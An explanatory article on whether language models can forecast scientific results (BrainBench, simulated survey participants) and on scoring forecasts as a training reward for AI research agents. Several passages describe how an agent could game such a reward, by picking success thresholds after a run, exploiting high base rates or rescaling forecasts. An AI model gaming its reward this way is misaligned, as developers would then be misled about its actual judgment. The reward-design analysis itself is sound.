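# Language models forecasting the outcomes of scientific experiments, and what it means for rewarding AI research agents

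## What it means to forecast an experiment, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting an experiment means stating how likely its possible results are before anyone has seen the data. Scientists do this informally whenever they decide what to test next. Given a description of a study, a language model can also give a probability that the hypothesis will hold up, or guess how large an effect will be. Researchers have tested such forecasts in several sciences since 2024, and interest grew after a neuroscience test in which models picked the true version of a study's abstract more often than human experts did.

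An AI research agent is a language model that plans, runs and reports experiments with tools and little human help. Its developers want it to judge which experiments are worth running, but this is hard to train because nobody can score that judgment directly. Forecasts may offer an indirect way to do so. The agent predicts a result before seeing it, and developers use the gap between the prediction and the result to set a training reward, the quantity that training pushes a model to raise. If models can foresee results, this reward might measure scientific judgment, but it might also be easy for the agent to earn. Which of these happens depends largely on how the forecasts are scored.

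### A forecast-based reward, step by step

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, built most of the machinery, though as an evaluation and not as a training reward. Six frontier models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each read recent papers on language processing and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper. The procedure ran like this:

1. The agent filed a short design for each experiment, with a hypothesis, the closest earlier work and one event that would count as a "yes": a named statistic passing a threshold fixed in advance.
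2. The agent stated a probability that the event would occur.
3. A separate model, which saw neither the probability nor the proposer's name, wrote the code and ran the experiment. The evaluation software then threw away the submitted results and reran the evaluation on a fresh machine, and the rerun settled whether the event had occurred.
4. The software computed the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

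A forecast-based reward also requires feeding the score back into training. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained models with the reward 1 − (*p* − *θ*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *θ* is 1 if the data support the hypothesis and 0 if they do not. A model that states 0.8 receives 0.96 when *θ* is 1 and 0.36 when *θ* is 0. The models judged hypotheses against published biology data and ran no experiments, but the formula would work just as well at the end of Kanke's procedure.

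In preregistration, scientists file a public, dated description of a study's design and analysis before they know the results. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends it for AI research because it lets reviewers distinguish a prediction from a "postdiction", an account fitted to the result afterwards. Kanke's data show why the threshold for success should be set before the run. Four of the proposals tested the same claim about language models, and all three reviewing models read all four results as support for it. Three proposals required a gap of 5 percentage points and came out as a "yes", while the fourth required 8 points and came out as a "no". An agent that could choose the threshold after the run would almost never get a forecast wrong.

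Forecasts need the same protection as designs. In *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a forecasting contest for AI agents, each agent first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast and reveals the forecast only after the deadline, so anyone can check that the two match. These protections don't limit which experiments an agent proposes, and that choice gives it other ways to score well.

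### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives them a worse expected score.

Two strictly proper rules dominate the literature. The Brier score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a way to grade weather forecasts. For *N* forecasts, with *p* the stated probability and *y* the outcome (1 or 0), it is

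$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened,

$$\text{log score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

and higher is better.

The proof that the Brier score favours honesty takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and costs the forecaster (1 − *p*)², and otherwise it costs *p*². The expected cost is

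$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term does not contain *p*, so the stated forecast cannot change it. The first term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore expects to lose 0.21 by stating 0.7 and 0.30 by stating 1.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) lists accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of one half, as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 gets the same score by stating 0.99, so an agent trained on accuracy would have no reason to learn to report 0.6 instead.

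The Brier and log scores differ mainly when forecasts are near certainty. If an agent states 0.99 and the event fails to occur, the Brier penalty is 0.98. Stating 0.9999 would barely raise it, since the maximum is 1. The same change lowers the log score from about −4.6 to −9.2, and the log score has no lower bound. A developer who trains on it has to decide how to handle an agent that states exactly 1 and is wrong, because the score is then negative infinity.

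Many experiments produce a measurement rather than a yes-or-no result, and proper scoring rules exist for those too. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) grades experimental agents on the 95% range they report for an unknown quantity. The penalty equals the range's width plus, if the true value falls outside the range, 40 times the gap between that value and the nearer end. Both the width and the gap are measured on a logarithmic scale. If the true value is 0.70, the penalty is 0.025 for a range of 0.68 to 0.72, 0.60 for a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40, and 8.66 for a narrow range of 1.15 to 1.25 that misses the true value.

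### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 80% of the experiments it gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

A forecaster can be well calibrated but uninformative, or informative but poorly calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Its calibration is worse, because one in five of the 10%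 forecasts comes true. Its Brier score is still better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

The arithmetic behind this is a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group *k* contains *n* forecasts with average stated probability *p̄*, and a share *ō* of its events happen; the share across all the groups together is *b*, the base rate. Then

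$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so zero is the best score, despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination, and it is zero for anyone who always states the same number. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) shows that this split follows from the law of total variance, under which the overall variation in outcomes is the variation within groups plus the variation between them. The split is exact when forecasters use a handful of distinct probabilities. Otherwise someone has to choose the groups, and the choice can matter a lot. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the calibration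 of one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and then 11 groups, and got three drastically different pictures.

Poor calibration can outweigh the benefit of good discrimination. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, describes a forecaster who faces events with true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%, all equally common. The forecaster states the true probability every time, except that it states 100% for the 55% events. Resolution is then 0.029, reliability 0.034 and uncertainty 0.21. Because reliability exceeds resolution, the forecaster scores slightly worse than someone who always states 30%, despite stating the true probability for five out of six events.

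Real models showed a similar pattern in Igoe and colleagues' benchmark, which contains hypotheses about drug responses, gene dependencies and genetic associations, half of them true by construction. Before any special training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a random true hypothesis above a random false one about 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always forecasting 0.5.

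Researchers often score forecasts of effect size by the correlation between predicted and real treatment effects (the difference an intervention makes to an outcome). Correlation does not depend on scale, so a model's predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be badly wrong about how large they are.

### The trivial forecaster, and skill

A Brier score means little until one knows what ignorance would have scored on the same questions. A trivial forecaster is a rule that ignores the details of the experiment, such as always stating the base rate or always predicting no effect. Skill is the share of its error that a real forecaster removes:

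$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{forecaster's error}}{\text{trivial forecaster's error}}$$

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one that matches the trivial rule, and negative for one that does worse. Weather forecasters have long scored their forecasts this way, using the historical average for the place and season as the trivial rule.

If 90% of the hypotheses a laboratory tests hold, a forecaster who always says 0.9, without reading a single design, loses 0.01 on nine experiments in ten and 0.81 on the tenth, for a Brier score of 0.09. In a second laboratory, where only half of the hypotheses hold, the best constant forecast is 0.5, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who scores 0.09 there has a skill of 64%, but the same score in the first laboratory shows no skill, because the constant forecast already achieves it.

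| Share of hypotheses that hold | Brier score of always stating that share | Average reward under 1 − (*p* − *θ*)² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The right-hand column is worrying for anyone designing a reward. At a base rate of 90%, an agent that knows nothing about its experiments scores 0.91 out of a possible 1, so scientific knowledge can add at most 0.09.

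Kanke's results show how misleading raw scores can be. Across all the experiments, the agents scored 0.192, against 0.240 for always forecasting the base rate from the other papers' experiments, which is a skill of 20%. On their own proposals, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222, but most of that gap comes from how often the events occurred, which was 20% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 55% for Claude Fable 5.1. Constant forecasts at those rates would have scored 0.16 and about 0.25, so the models' skill was roughly 25% and 10%. This comparison is a little harsh on both models because the constants use rates known only after the experiments.

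Rewarding an agent for skill instead of its raw score can encourage dishonest forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. A skill score divides the agent's error by the trivial forecaster's, which depends on the same outcomes, so the agent can sometimes gain by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. For the Brier score, this gain shrinks as forecasts accumulate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead subtract the agent's Brier score from that of a reference forecaster, in their case prediction-market prices. This keeps honest forecasts optimal because nothing the agent states affects the reference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved questions, and an edge of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. An agent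 that runs a few dozen experiments would therefore get a very noisy signal of its judgment.

### Training cutoffs and leakage

All these scores are valid measures of forecasting skill only if the forecaster does not already know the answer. A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data, and a fair test uses results that became public later. Otherwise there may be leakage, meaning that a result reaches the model before it forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) separates leakage through the inputs, such as a search result from after the forecast date, from leakage into the model's weights, which cleaning the test set cannot remove. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example from economics: a model reading a 2021 statement from the US central bank can remember that inflation later rose, so it does not need to infer this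 from the statement. A score alone cannot distinguish leakage from skill. For example, suppose half the hypotheses in a test hold, and a forecaster with no judgment remembers one result in five and gives a probability of 0.5 for the rest. Its Brier score is 0.20 and its skill is 20%, the same as that of Kanke's agents.

A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month, though they note that it may have guessed the date from earlier reports that the meeting was planned. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead.

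A research agent that forecasts a new experiment can't recall or look up the result, because nobody has it yet. This no longer holds if the agent proposes something that another group has already published. Kanke therefore used papers that first appeared in August and September 2026, so that there would be little follow-up work for the agents to find, and had two models search the literature for earlier versions of every proposal.

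## Picking the true result from two versions of an abstract: neuroscience

BrainBench is the neuroscience test that drew attention to this subject. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues presented it in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, which appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* that November.

Luo and colleagues took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and paired each with a false version. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the false versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote another 100. Each false version keeps the background and methods but changes the result, for example by turning an increase into a decrease or swapping the roles of two brain regions. It also had to be coherent, so reversing one finding often meant reversing later sentences that depended on it. The test-taker sees both versions and picks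 the published one, so random guessing would score about 50%.

The human participants were 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and faculty, with an average of ten years in the field. Each judged nine pairs of abstracts and rated their confidence and expertise for each pair. They could not use outside sources, and the researchers dropped any answer where the participant recognized the study.

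### How a model makes its choice

Luo and colleagues did not ask the models which version was true. They compared the two versions' perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. For an abstract *X* with *t* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(X)=\exp\left\{-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right\}$$

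where *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If the model had expected every token with certainty, the perplexity would be 1. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer:

$$X_{\text{chosen}}=\begin{cases}X_{\text{orig}} & \text{if } \text{PPL}(X_{\text{orig}})<\text{PPL}(X_{\text{alt}})\\ X_{\text{alt}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

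Here is an invented abstract, much shorter than a real one:

> Sleep helps animals keep new memories. We taught mice the location of a hidden platform, then silenced the hippocampus while they slept. The next day, these mice found the platform more slowly than untreated mice.

The false version has "quickly" instead of "slowly". Suppose each version is 40 tokens long, and a model gives "slowly" a probability of 0.5 and "quickly" a probability of 0.1. If the log probabilities of the other 39 tokens add up to −80 in both versions, the perplexity is 7.52 for the original and 7.83 for the false version, so the model gets this pair right.

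A fivefold difference in probability changes the perplexity by only 4%, because the formula averages over all 40 tokens and 39 of them contribute the same amount to both versions. Only tokens whose probabilities differ between the versions affect the choice. In a real abstract, these include tokens after the altered word, since the result stated earlier may make them more or less probable. Luo and colleagues found that when a model chose wrongly at the first altered word, its choice was correct by the end of the abstract 20% of the time.

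### Scores

The method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Luo and colleagues used 15 models with public weights, from the Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral and Galactica families. On the 200 pairs written by neuroscientists, the models averaged 81.4% and the human experts 63.4%. Every model beat the human average. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on each item raised human accuracy to just 66.2%. The models made about 63% fewer errors than a coin flip would, and the experts about 27% fewer. Results were similar on the pairs GPT-4 wrote.

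Models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) did about as well as models many times larger. Chat versions, which developers train further to hold conversations, scored 2 to 4 percentage points below their base versions. Luo and colleagues suspect that this chat training hinders scientific inference. But it also changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, so it could lower a perplexity-based score without removing any scientific knowledge.

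Luo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B further on 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. The resulting model, BrainGPT, scored 86%, up from 83%. That is a net gain of six pairs out of 200, which is weak evidence of better forecasting. If BrainGPT had corrected eight of Mistral-7B's errors and made two new ones, for instance, a standard sign test could not have distinguished the improvement from luck. Luo and colleagues do report a highly significant test, but it was of the change in perplexity on the true abstracts. Further training on neuroscience should lower perplexity on any neuroscience abstract, whether or not it helps a model tell true results from false ones.

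Models and people had difficulty with different pairs. Luo and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty for a model by how much lower the true version's perplexity was than the altered version's, and its difficulty for the experts by the share who answered correctly. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. Noise in the human measure probably explains some of this difference, because only about five people judged each pair.

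### Had the models already seen the results?

All the abstracts came out in 2023. Thirteen of the 15 models have stated training cutoffs in 2022, and the two Mistral models have no disclosed cutoff. Even a 2022 cutoff does not rule out leakage, since many papers appear as preprints long before a journal publishes them, and Galactica's training data included biology preprints. Luo and colleagues ran several checks for leakage.

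One of them used zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Because zlib has no training data, the size of its compressed file reflects how complicated a text is in itself. Luo and colleagues divided this measure by the model's perplexity:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{ZLIB}(X)}{\text{PPL}(X)}$$

If a text is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict, the model has probably memorized it. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in training data, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, this test probably can't detect a paper that appeared only once in the training data. For models whose training data Luo and colleagues knew, the ratio of compressed size to perplexity overlapped heavily between papers inside and outside that data. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store papers as general patterns. But a single exposure might still be enough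 to change which of two nearly identical abstracts a model picks.

The researchers also compared abstracts from early and late 2023. Earlier papers are more likely to have had a preprint before the cutoff, so leakage should make them easier. For the largest model in each of three families, the correlations between publication date and difficulty were 0.00, −0.03 and 0.03. These results are better evidence against leakage, though 200 pairs are too few to rule out a correlation of around 0.1.

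The cleanest way to rule out leakage is to train a model from scratch on a known set of papers. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained versions of GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The 124-million-parameter version scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and the 774-million-parameter version scored 72%.

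| Test-taker | Accuracy | Share of a coin flip's errors removed | End of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 63.4% | 27% | – |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, neuroscience only | 63% | 26% | 2022 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, neuroscience only | 72% | 44% | 2022 |
| Average of the 15 general models | 81.4% | 63% | mostly 2022 |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 66% | undisclosed |
| BrainGPT (Mistral-7B with extra training) | 86% | 72% | undisclosed for the base model |

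So a model can beat the experts without any leakage. The gap between 72% and 81.4% might come from larger models and broader training, but the evidence that none of it comes from leakage is weaker. Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 82.5%, but it came out in April 2024, after the journal had published all the abstracts, so its score is even weaker evidence of foresight.

Based on the small models' results, Luo, Sun and Love suggest that statistical patterns in the neuroscience literature may explain the scores, without requiring the reasoning abilities that might emerge from broader training. The small models' training set was about 0.065% of the size of Llama 2's. GPT-2 needed a token vocabulary built from neuroscience text to reach 63% with this training, because the standard vocabulary breaks many technical terms into fragments.

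### Do the models use the methods?

A model could do well on BrainBench by preferring results that sound usual, without considering the experiment. To test this, Luo and colleagues removed the background and methods and showed the models only the sentences that contained an altered result. Accuracy dropped sharply. The accuracy on these sentences alone is a more demanding baseline than a coin flip, because it shows how well a forecaster can do when it knows the claim but not the study.

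They also replaced the text around the result with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so the models still had neuroscience context, but not about the right study. Accuracy fell, though less than when the models had no context. Some of the benefit of context therefore comes from having text from the right field, and the rest from information about the particular study.

These checks show that the models combine information from across the abstract, but they can't show that the models infer the result from the methods. A model might instead detect that a false result conflicts with another part of the text, such as the opening claim or the conclusion. Removing or scrambling the context would prevent that too.

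### "Calibrated" confidence

Luo and colleagues describe both the models and the experts as well calibrated, but in an unusual sense. They treated the gap between the two perplexities as the model's confidence, sorted the 200 pairs by this gap and divided them into 20 groups of ten. For all 15 models, accuracy tended to be higher in groups with larger gaps. This is evidence of discrimination, but it can't show calibration in the usual sense because the models stated no probabilities.

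It is possible to get probabilities from the perplexities. If both versions have *t* tokens and exactly one is real, the model's implied probability that the original is the real one is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\text{PPL}_{\text{orig}}/\text{PPL}_{\text{alt}}\right)^{t}}$$

For the mouse abstract this gives 83%, which matches the odds of five to one between "slowly" and "quickly". Real abstracts are longer, and the exponent grows with length, so even a small difference in perplexity gives extreme odds. In an abstract of 300 tokens, perplexities of 8.0 and 8.2 would imply odds of about 1,650 to 1. A model that regularly gave such odds but got a fifth of the pairs wrong would be severely overconfident and would get a very poor log score.

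Luo and colleagues fitted curves relating the perplexity gap to the chance of a correct answer. These curves could turn the gaps into more sensible probabilities, but they used them only to confirm that larger gaps went with more correct answers. BrainBench therefore gives no Brier score, and a developer can't work out from its accuracy figures how much reward a model would get under a forecast-based scheme.

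The ranking is still useful for combining judgments. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) combined human and model answers into a team answer, weighting each by its confidence. On the 100 pairs from GPT-4, adding a person to any team of Llama 2 chat models improved its accuracy, even though the people were less accurate on their own. Without the confidence weighting, the improvement was no longer reliable. The researchers chose models that were not the best on BrainBench, because a person has less to add to a much stronger teammate.

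### Reading neuroscience backwards

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) examined what the models have learned. They trained GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, then tested them on reversed BrainBench abstracts. The smallest backward model matched the human experts, and the largest beat them. Backward models did slightly better than forward ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

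Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that language models are general pattern learners, which can find predictive structure in almost any orderly input. On this view, a high score is no evidence that a model processes language as people do. A model that does just as well on reversed text, which no scientist could read, may still understand the experiment it describes, because reversing a text destroys none of its information. If papers link silencing the hippocampus to poor memory, the backward papers contain the same link. Their result therefore fits both a model that has learned a good deal of neuroscience and one that has only learned which phrases tend to occur together.

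There is also a mathematical reason to expect equal scores. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that perplexity depends only on the joint probability of all the tokens, so a perfect model would find a text equally surprising in any order. Treat an abstract as methods *M* followed by a result *R*. Then

$$P(M)\,P(R\mid M)=P(M,R)=P(R)\,P(M\mid R)$$

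The left side describes a forecaster who reads the methods and then judges how likely the result is, while the right side describes someone who starts from the result and judges how well the methods fit it. Both arrive at the same number. A good BrainBench score therefore shows that a model can tell whether the parts of an abstract belong together. This ability is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't require the model to go from methods to results.

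Luo, Xu and colleagues also corrected the 2024 experiment, which three of the four had run. The earlier models lacked a token marking the start of each text, and the forward and backward models split the text into different tokens, so their perplexities were not comparable. For the new study, they trained 27 GPT-2 models, a third of them on text with the tokens in reverse order. Forward and backward models again performed about equally on BrainBench. However, the new study did not reproduce the earlier finding that backward models agreed less than forward models with human experts about which pairs were difficult. In 2024, the correlation with experts was 0.05 for backward models and 0.13 for forward models. In the corrected study, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.12, too close to distinguish.

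### From choosing an abstract to foreseeing a result

BrainBench shows the model the correct result and one false alternative, and the model has to choose between them. A scientist predicting an experiment's result has to think of the possibilities first, and models are far less accurate when they must do the same. The two-option format is less of a problem for a forecast-based reward, where the agent often gives a probability for a single yes-or-no event. But unlike in BrainBench, the alternative is not made by editing a known result, and the predicted events won't necessarily happen half the time.

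The editing may also reveal which abstract was altered. The instructions for GPT-4 list mistakes it had made in earlier attempts, such as edits that contradicted the paper's conclusion or left one sentence inconsistent with the next. Human experts checked the pairs, but subtler traces might remain, and a model that scores every token is well suited to detecting them, even without any knowledge of neuroscience.

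A more basic problem is that scientists write abstracts after they know their results. The mouse abstract opens by saying that sleep helps animals keep new memories, which makes slower mice seem the natural outcome. If the mice had been faster, the abstract might have opened by saying that the sleeping brain clears away old memories. Either opening would be honest, but it would also hint at the result. Luo and colleagues kept the background fixed when they changed the results, so any such hint favours the true version. An agent forecasting a new experiment has no such hints, because nobody knows the result yet. Testing models on descriptions that scientists wrote before collecting data, such as preregistrations, would avoid this problem.

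The abstracts also come only from published papers, and journals tend to favour some results over others. A model may learn which results get published as well as which results experiments produce, and a correct answer on BrainBench counts the same whichever knowledge it came from.

Published results are also mostly compatible with earlier work, which helps a method that chooses the less surprising text. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact (2025)* uses an abstract's perplexity to measure how surprising the research is. Rephrasing the same idea changed perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests that perplexity reflects more than wording. If so, the BrainBench rule in effect picks the more conventional finding. That choice will usually be right, but it will be wrong for the unexpected results that scientists most want to find.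 Luo and colleagues also worry that scientists might avoid experiments whose hypotheses a model rates as unlikely, and so miss breakthroughs.

A brief search of preprints found no published critique of BrainBench and no rerun with frontier models from 2025 or 2026. Luo and Love also co-wrote all four follow-up studies on BrainBench described here, so independent evidence is scarce. The method has spread to at least one other field. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment (2026)* uses the same comparison of original and altered abstracts to test small models.

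Rerunning BrainBench on current models would require new abstracts, since newer models may well have been trained on the 2023 ones. Models with private weights would also have to answer in words, because outsiders generally can't compute their perplexity. Luo and colleagues avoided asking for answers in words because they thought these might be less reliable than a model's internal probabilities. They also suspected, but did not test, that step-by-step reasoning would not help, because predicting neuroscience results seemed to them to depend on many weak signals rather than deduction.

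## Simulating participants to predict social-science effects

BrainBench scored models on their internal probabilities, but social scientists have mostly used the answers that models write. Because social-science experiments are about people, a language model can answer a survey as if it were a participant. If it does this for thousands of imaginary participants, researchers can calculate a predicted effect just as they would from real data.

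### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

Take an invented experiment on whether a short message about air pollution raises support for a fuel tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. A simulation of it has four steps:

1. Researchers write profiles of many imaginary people who together resemble the population.
2. The model reads one profile, then either the message or a neutral text, then the survey question, and answers as that person would.
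3. Researchers average the answers separately for each text.
4. They subtract the neutral text's average from the message's average.

In symbols, with *ŷ* for a simulated answer and *n*₁ and *n*₀ for the number of imaginary people who read the message and the neutral text,

$$\text{predicted effect}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{message}}\hat y_i-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{neutral}}\hat y_i$$

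If the averages are 58 and 52, the predicted effect is 6 points. To compare effects across different scales, researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much individual answers vary. With an SD of 25 points, the effect is 0.24 SD.

An effect size in SDs depends on whether the SD comes from real or simulated participants. Li and Ji (2026) note in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that simulations can get averages right while making individuals too similar. If the simulated answers had an SD of only 12 points, dividing by that would turn the same 6 points into 0.5 SD.

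Profiles can be very detailed. One in Li and Ji's study describes a 39-year-old American man with a college education who owns a vacuum cleaner and puts himself at 87 on a scale from extremely liberal (0) to extremely conservative (100).

The alternative is to describe the experiment to the model and ask how large the effect will be. This is much cheaper, since one question replaces thousands of simulated interviews. Cost can limit how many people are simulated. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a test in which the US polling organization created AI "digital twins" with the same characteristics as its survey respondents. For one survey of 8,512 people, Pew used a subsample of 6,700 because of the cost of running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But Pew could break the simulated answers down by party, age or race and see which groups the model misrepresented, which a single forecast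 of the overall effect doesn't allow.

A model that forecasts an experiment's result directly can also use background knowledge of the research field, such as how rarely a short message changes anyone's mind. A model simulating a single participant, such as a 39-year-old man, has no obvious way to use that knowledge, which may be one reason simulated effects tend to be too large.

### Seventy survey experiments

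The best-known test of simulated participants began as a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. Its predictions were as accurate as those of human forecasters, or more so.

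The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, with slightly different totals of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 received the design of each experiment, the answer scales, and profiles giving a person's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and worldview. In this version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, which is a demanding comparison because pooling cancels out many individual mistakes. Several prominent models with public weights also produced high correlations.

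Leakage is unlikely to explain the result. Many of the experiments were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, and in the working paper the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90, slightly higher than the overall figure. If the model had been relying on memorized results, it should have done worse on these studies. Unlike BrainBench, this test included unpublished results and gave the model the materials that real participants saw, rather than abstracts written with hindsight.

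But GPT-4's predicted effects were much too large. The economist Steve Bickley, in an article on the *Nature* study, writes that they were about twice the actual size. taz gives the same figure and adds that human forecasters also overestimated the effects.

### Why a high correlation can go with a large error

Suppose three messages have real effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 SD, and a model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is a perfect 1, because every prediction is exactly double the real effect. The squared errors tell a different story:

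| Forecaster | Predictions (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model that doubles every effect | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.047 |
| Always "no effect" | 0, 0, 0 | 0.047 |
| Always the mean effect | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.007 |

The model's error is seven times that of predicting the mean effect every time. It equals the error of always predicting no effect, because doubling an effect misses it by as much as predicting zero does.

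This applies beyond the tidy example. For forecasts *f* and real effects *t*, with a bar for the average over all the effects,

$$\overline{(f-t)^2}=\overline{f^2}-2\,\overline{ft}+\overline{t^2}$$

A forecaster who always predicts no effect has an error equal to the last term alone. "Twice too large" could mean that halving the forecasts gives the best fit to the real effects. In that case, the average of *ft* is half the average of *f*², so the first two terms cancel and the forecasts score the same as predicting no effect, however high the correlation. It could also mean that the forecasts are typically twice the size of the real effects. They would then score worse than predicting no effect unless they correlated perfectly with the real effects. On either reading, GPT-4's raw predictions would have scored roughly the same as always predicting no effect, or worse.

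This is easy to fix if similar experiments are available. Researchers can use them to estimate how much to shrink the predictions, then apply the same correction to new predictions. With a correlation of *r*, the best such correction gives a skill of *r*² relative to always predicting the mean effect, or 72% for *r* = 0.85.

Under a forecast-based reward that uses squared error, an agent that starts with GPT-4's tendency to overestimate effects could earn far more just by learning to halve its forecasts, without learning anything about any particular experiment. A reward based on correlation would remove this easy gain, but it would also give the agent no incentive to predict effect sizes accurately.

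Some decisions need only the ranking of effects. A health agency choosing one of ten vaccination messages wants the one that works best, so doubling all ten predicted effects would not change its choice. Bickley notes that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts helps here too, because the combination was more accurate than either alone.

### Lower correlations in megastudies

The *Nature* study also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The working paper had included nine megastudies, with 346 effects. Correlations were lower than in the 70 survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. According to taz, the megastudies included field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings rather than how they answer a survey.

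Real behaviour may be harder to simulate, but correlations can also fall because the real effects are more similar, even if the forecasts are just as accurate. Suppose a model's forecasts miss the real effects by a random amount with an SD of 0.12. The correlation is 0.86 if the real effects have an SD of 0.2, but only 0.38 if they have an SD of 0.05. A collection of unrelated experiments probably contains a wide range of effects. A megastudy often compares a couple of dozen mild interventions aimed at the same outcome, so its effects are likely to be closer together and harder to rank.

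This matters for AI research agents because their experiments may resemble a megastudy more than a varied archive. An agent that tries twenty small changes to the same training method has to predict which will help slightly more than the others.

### Asking for the effects directly

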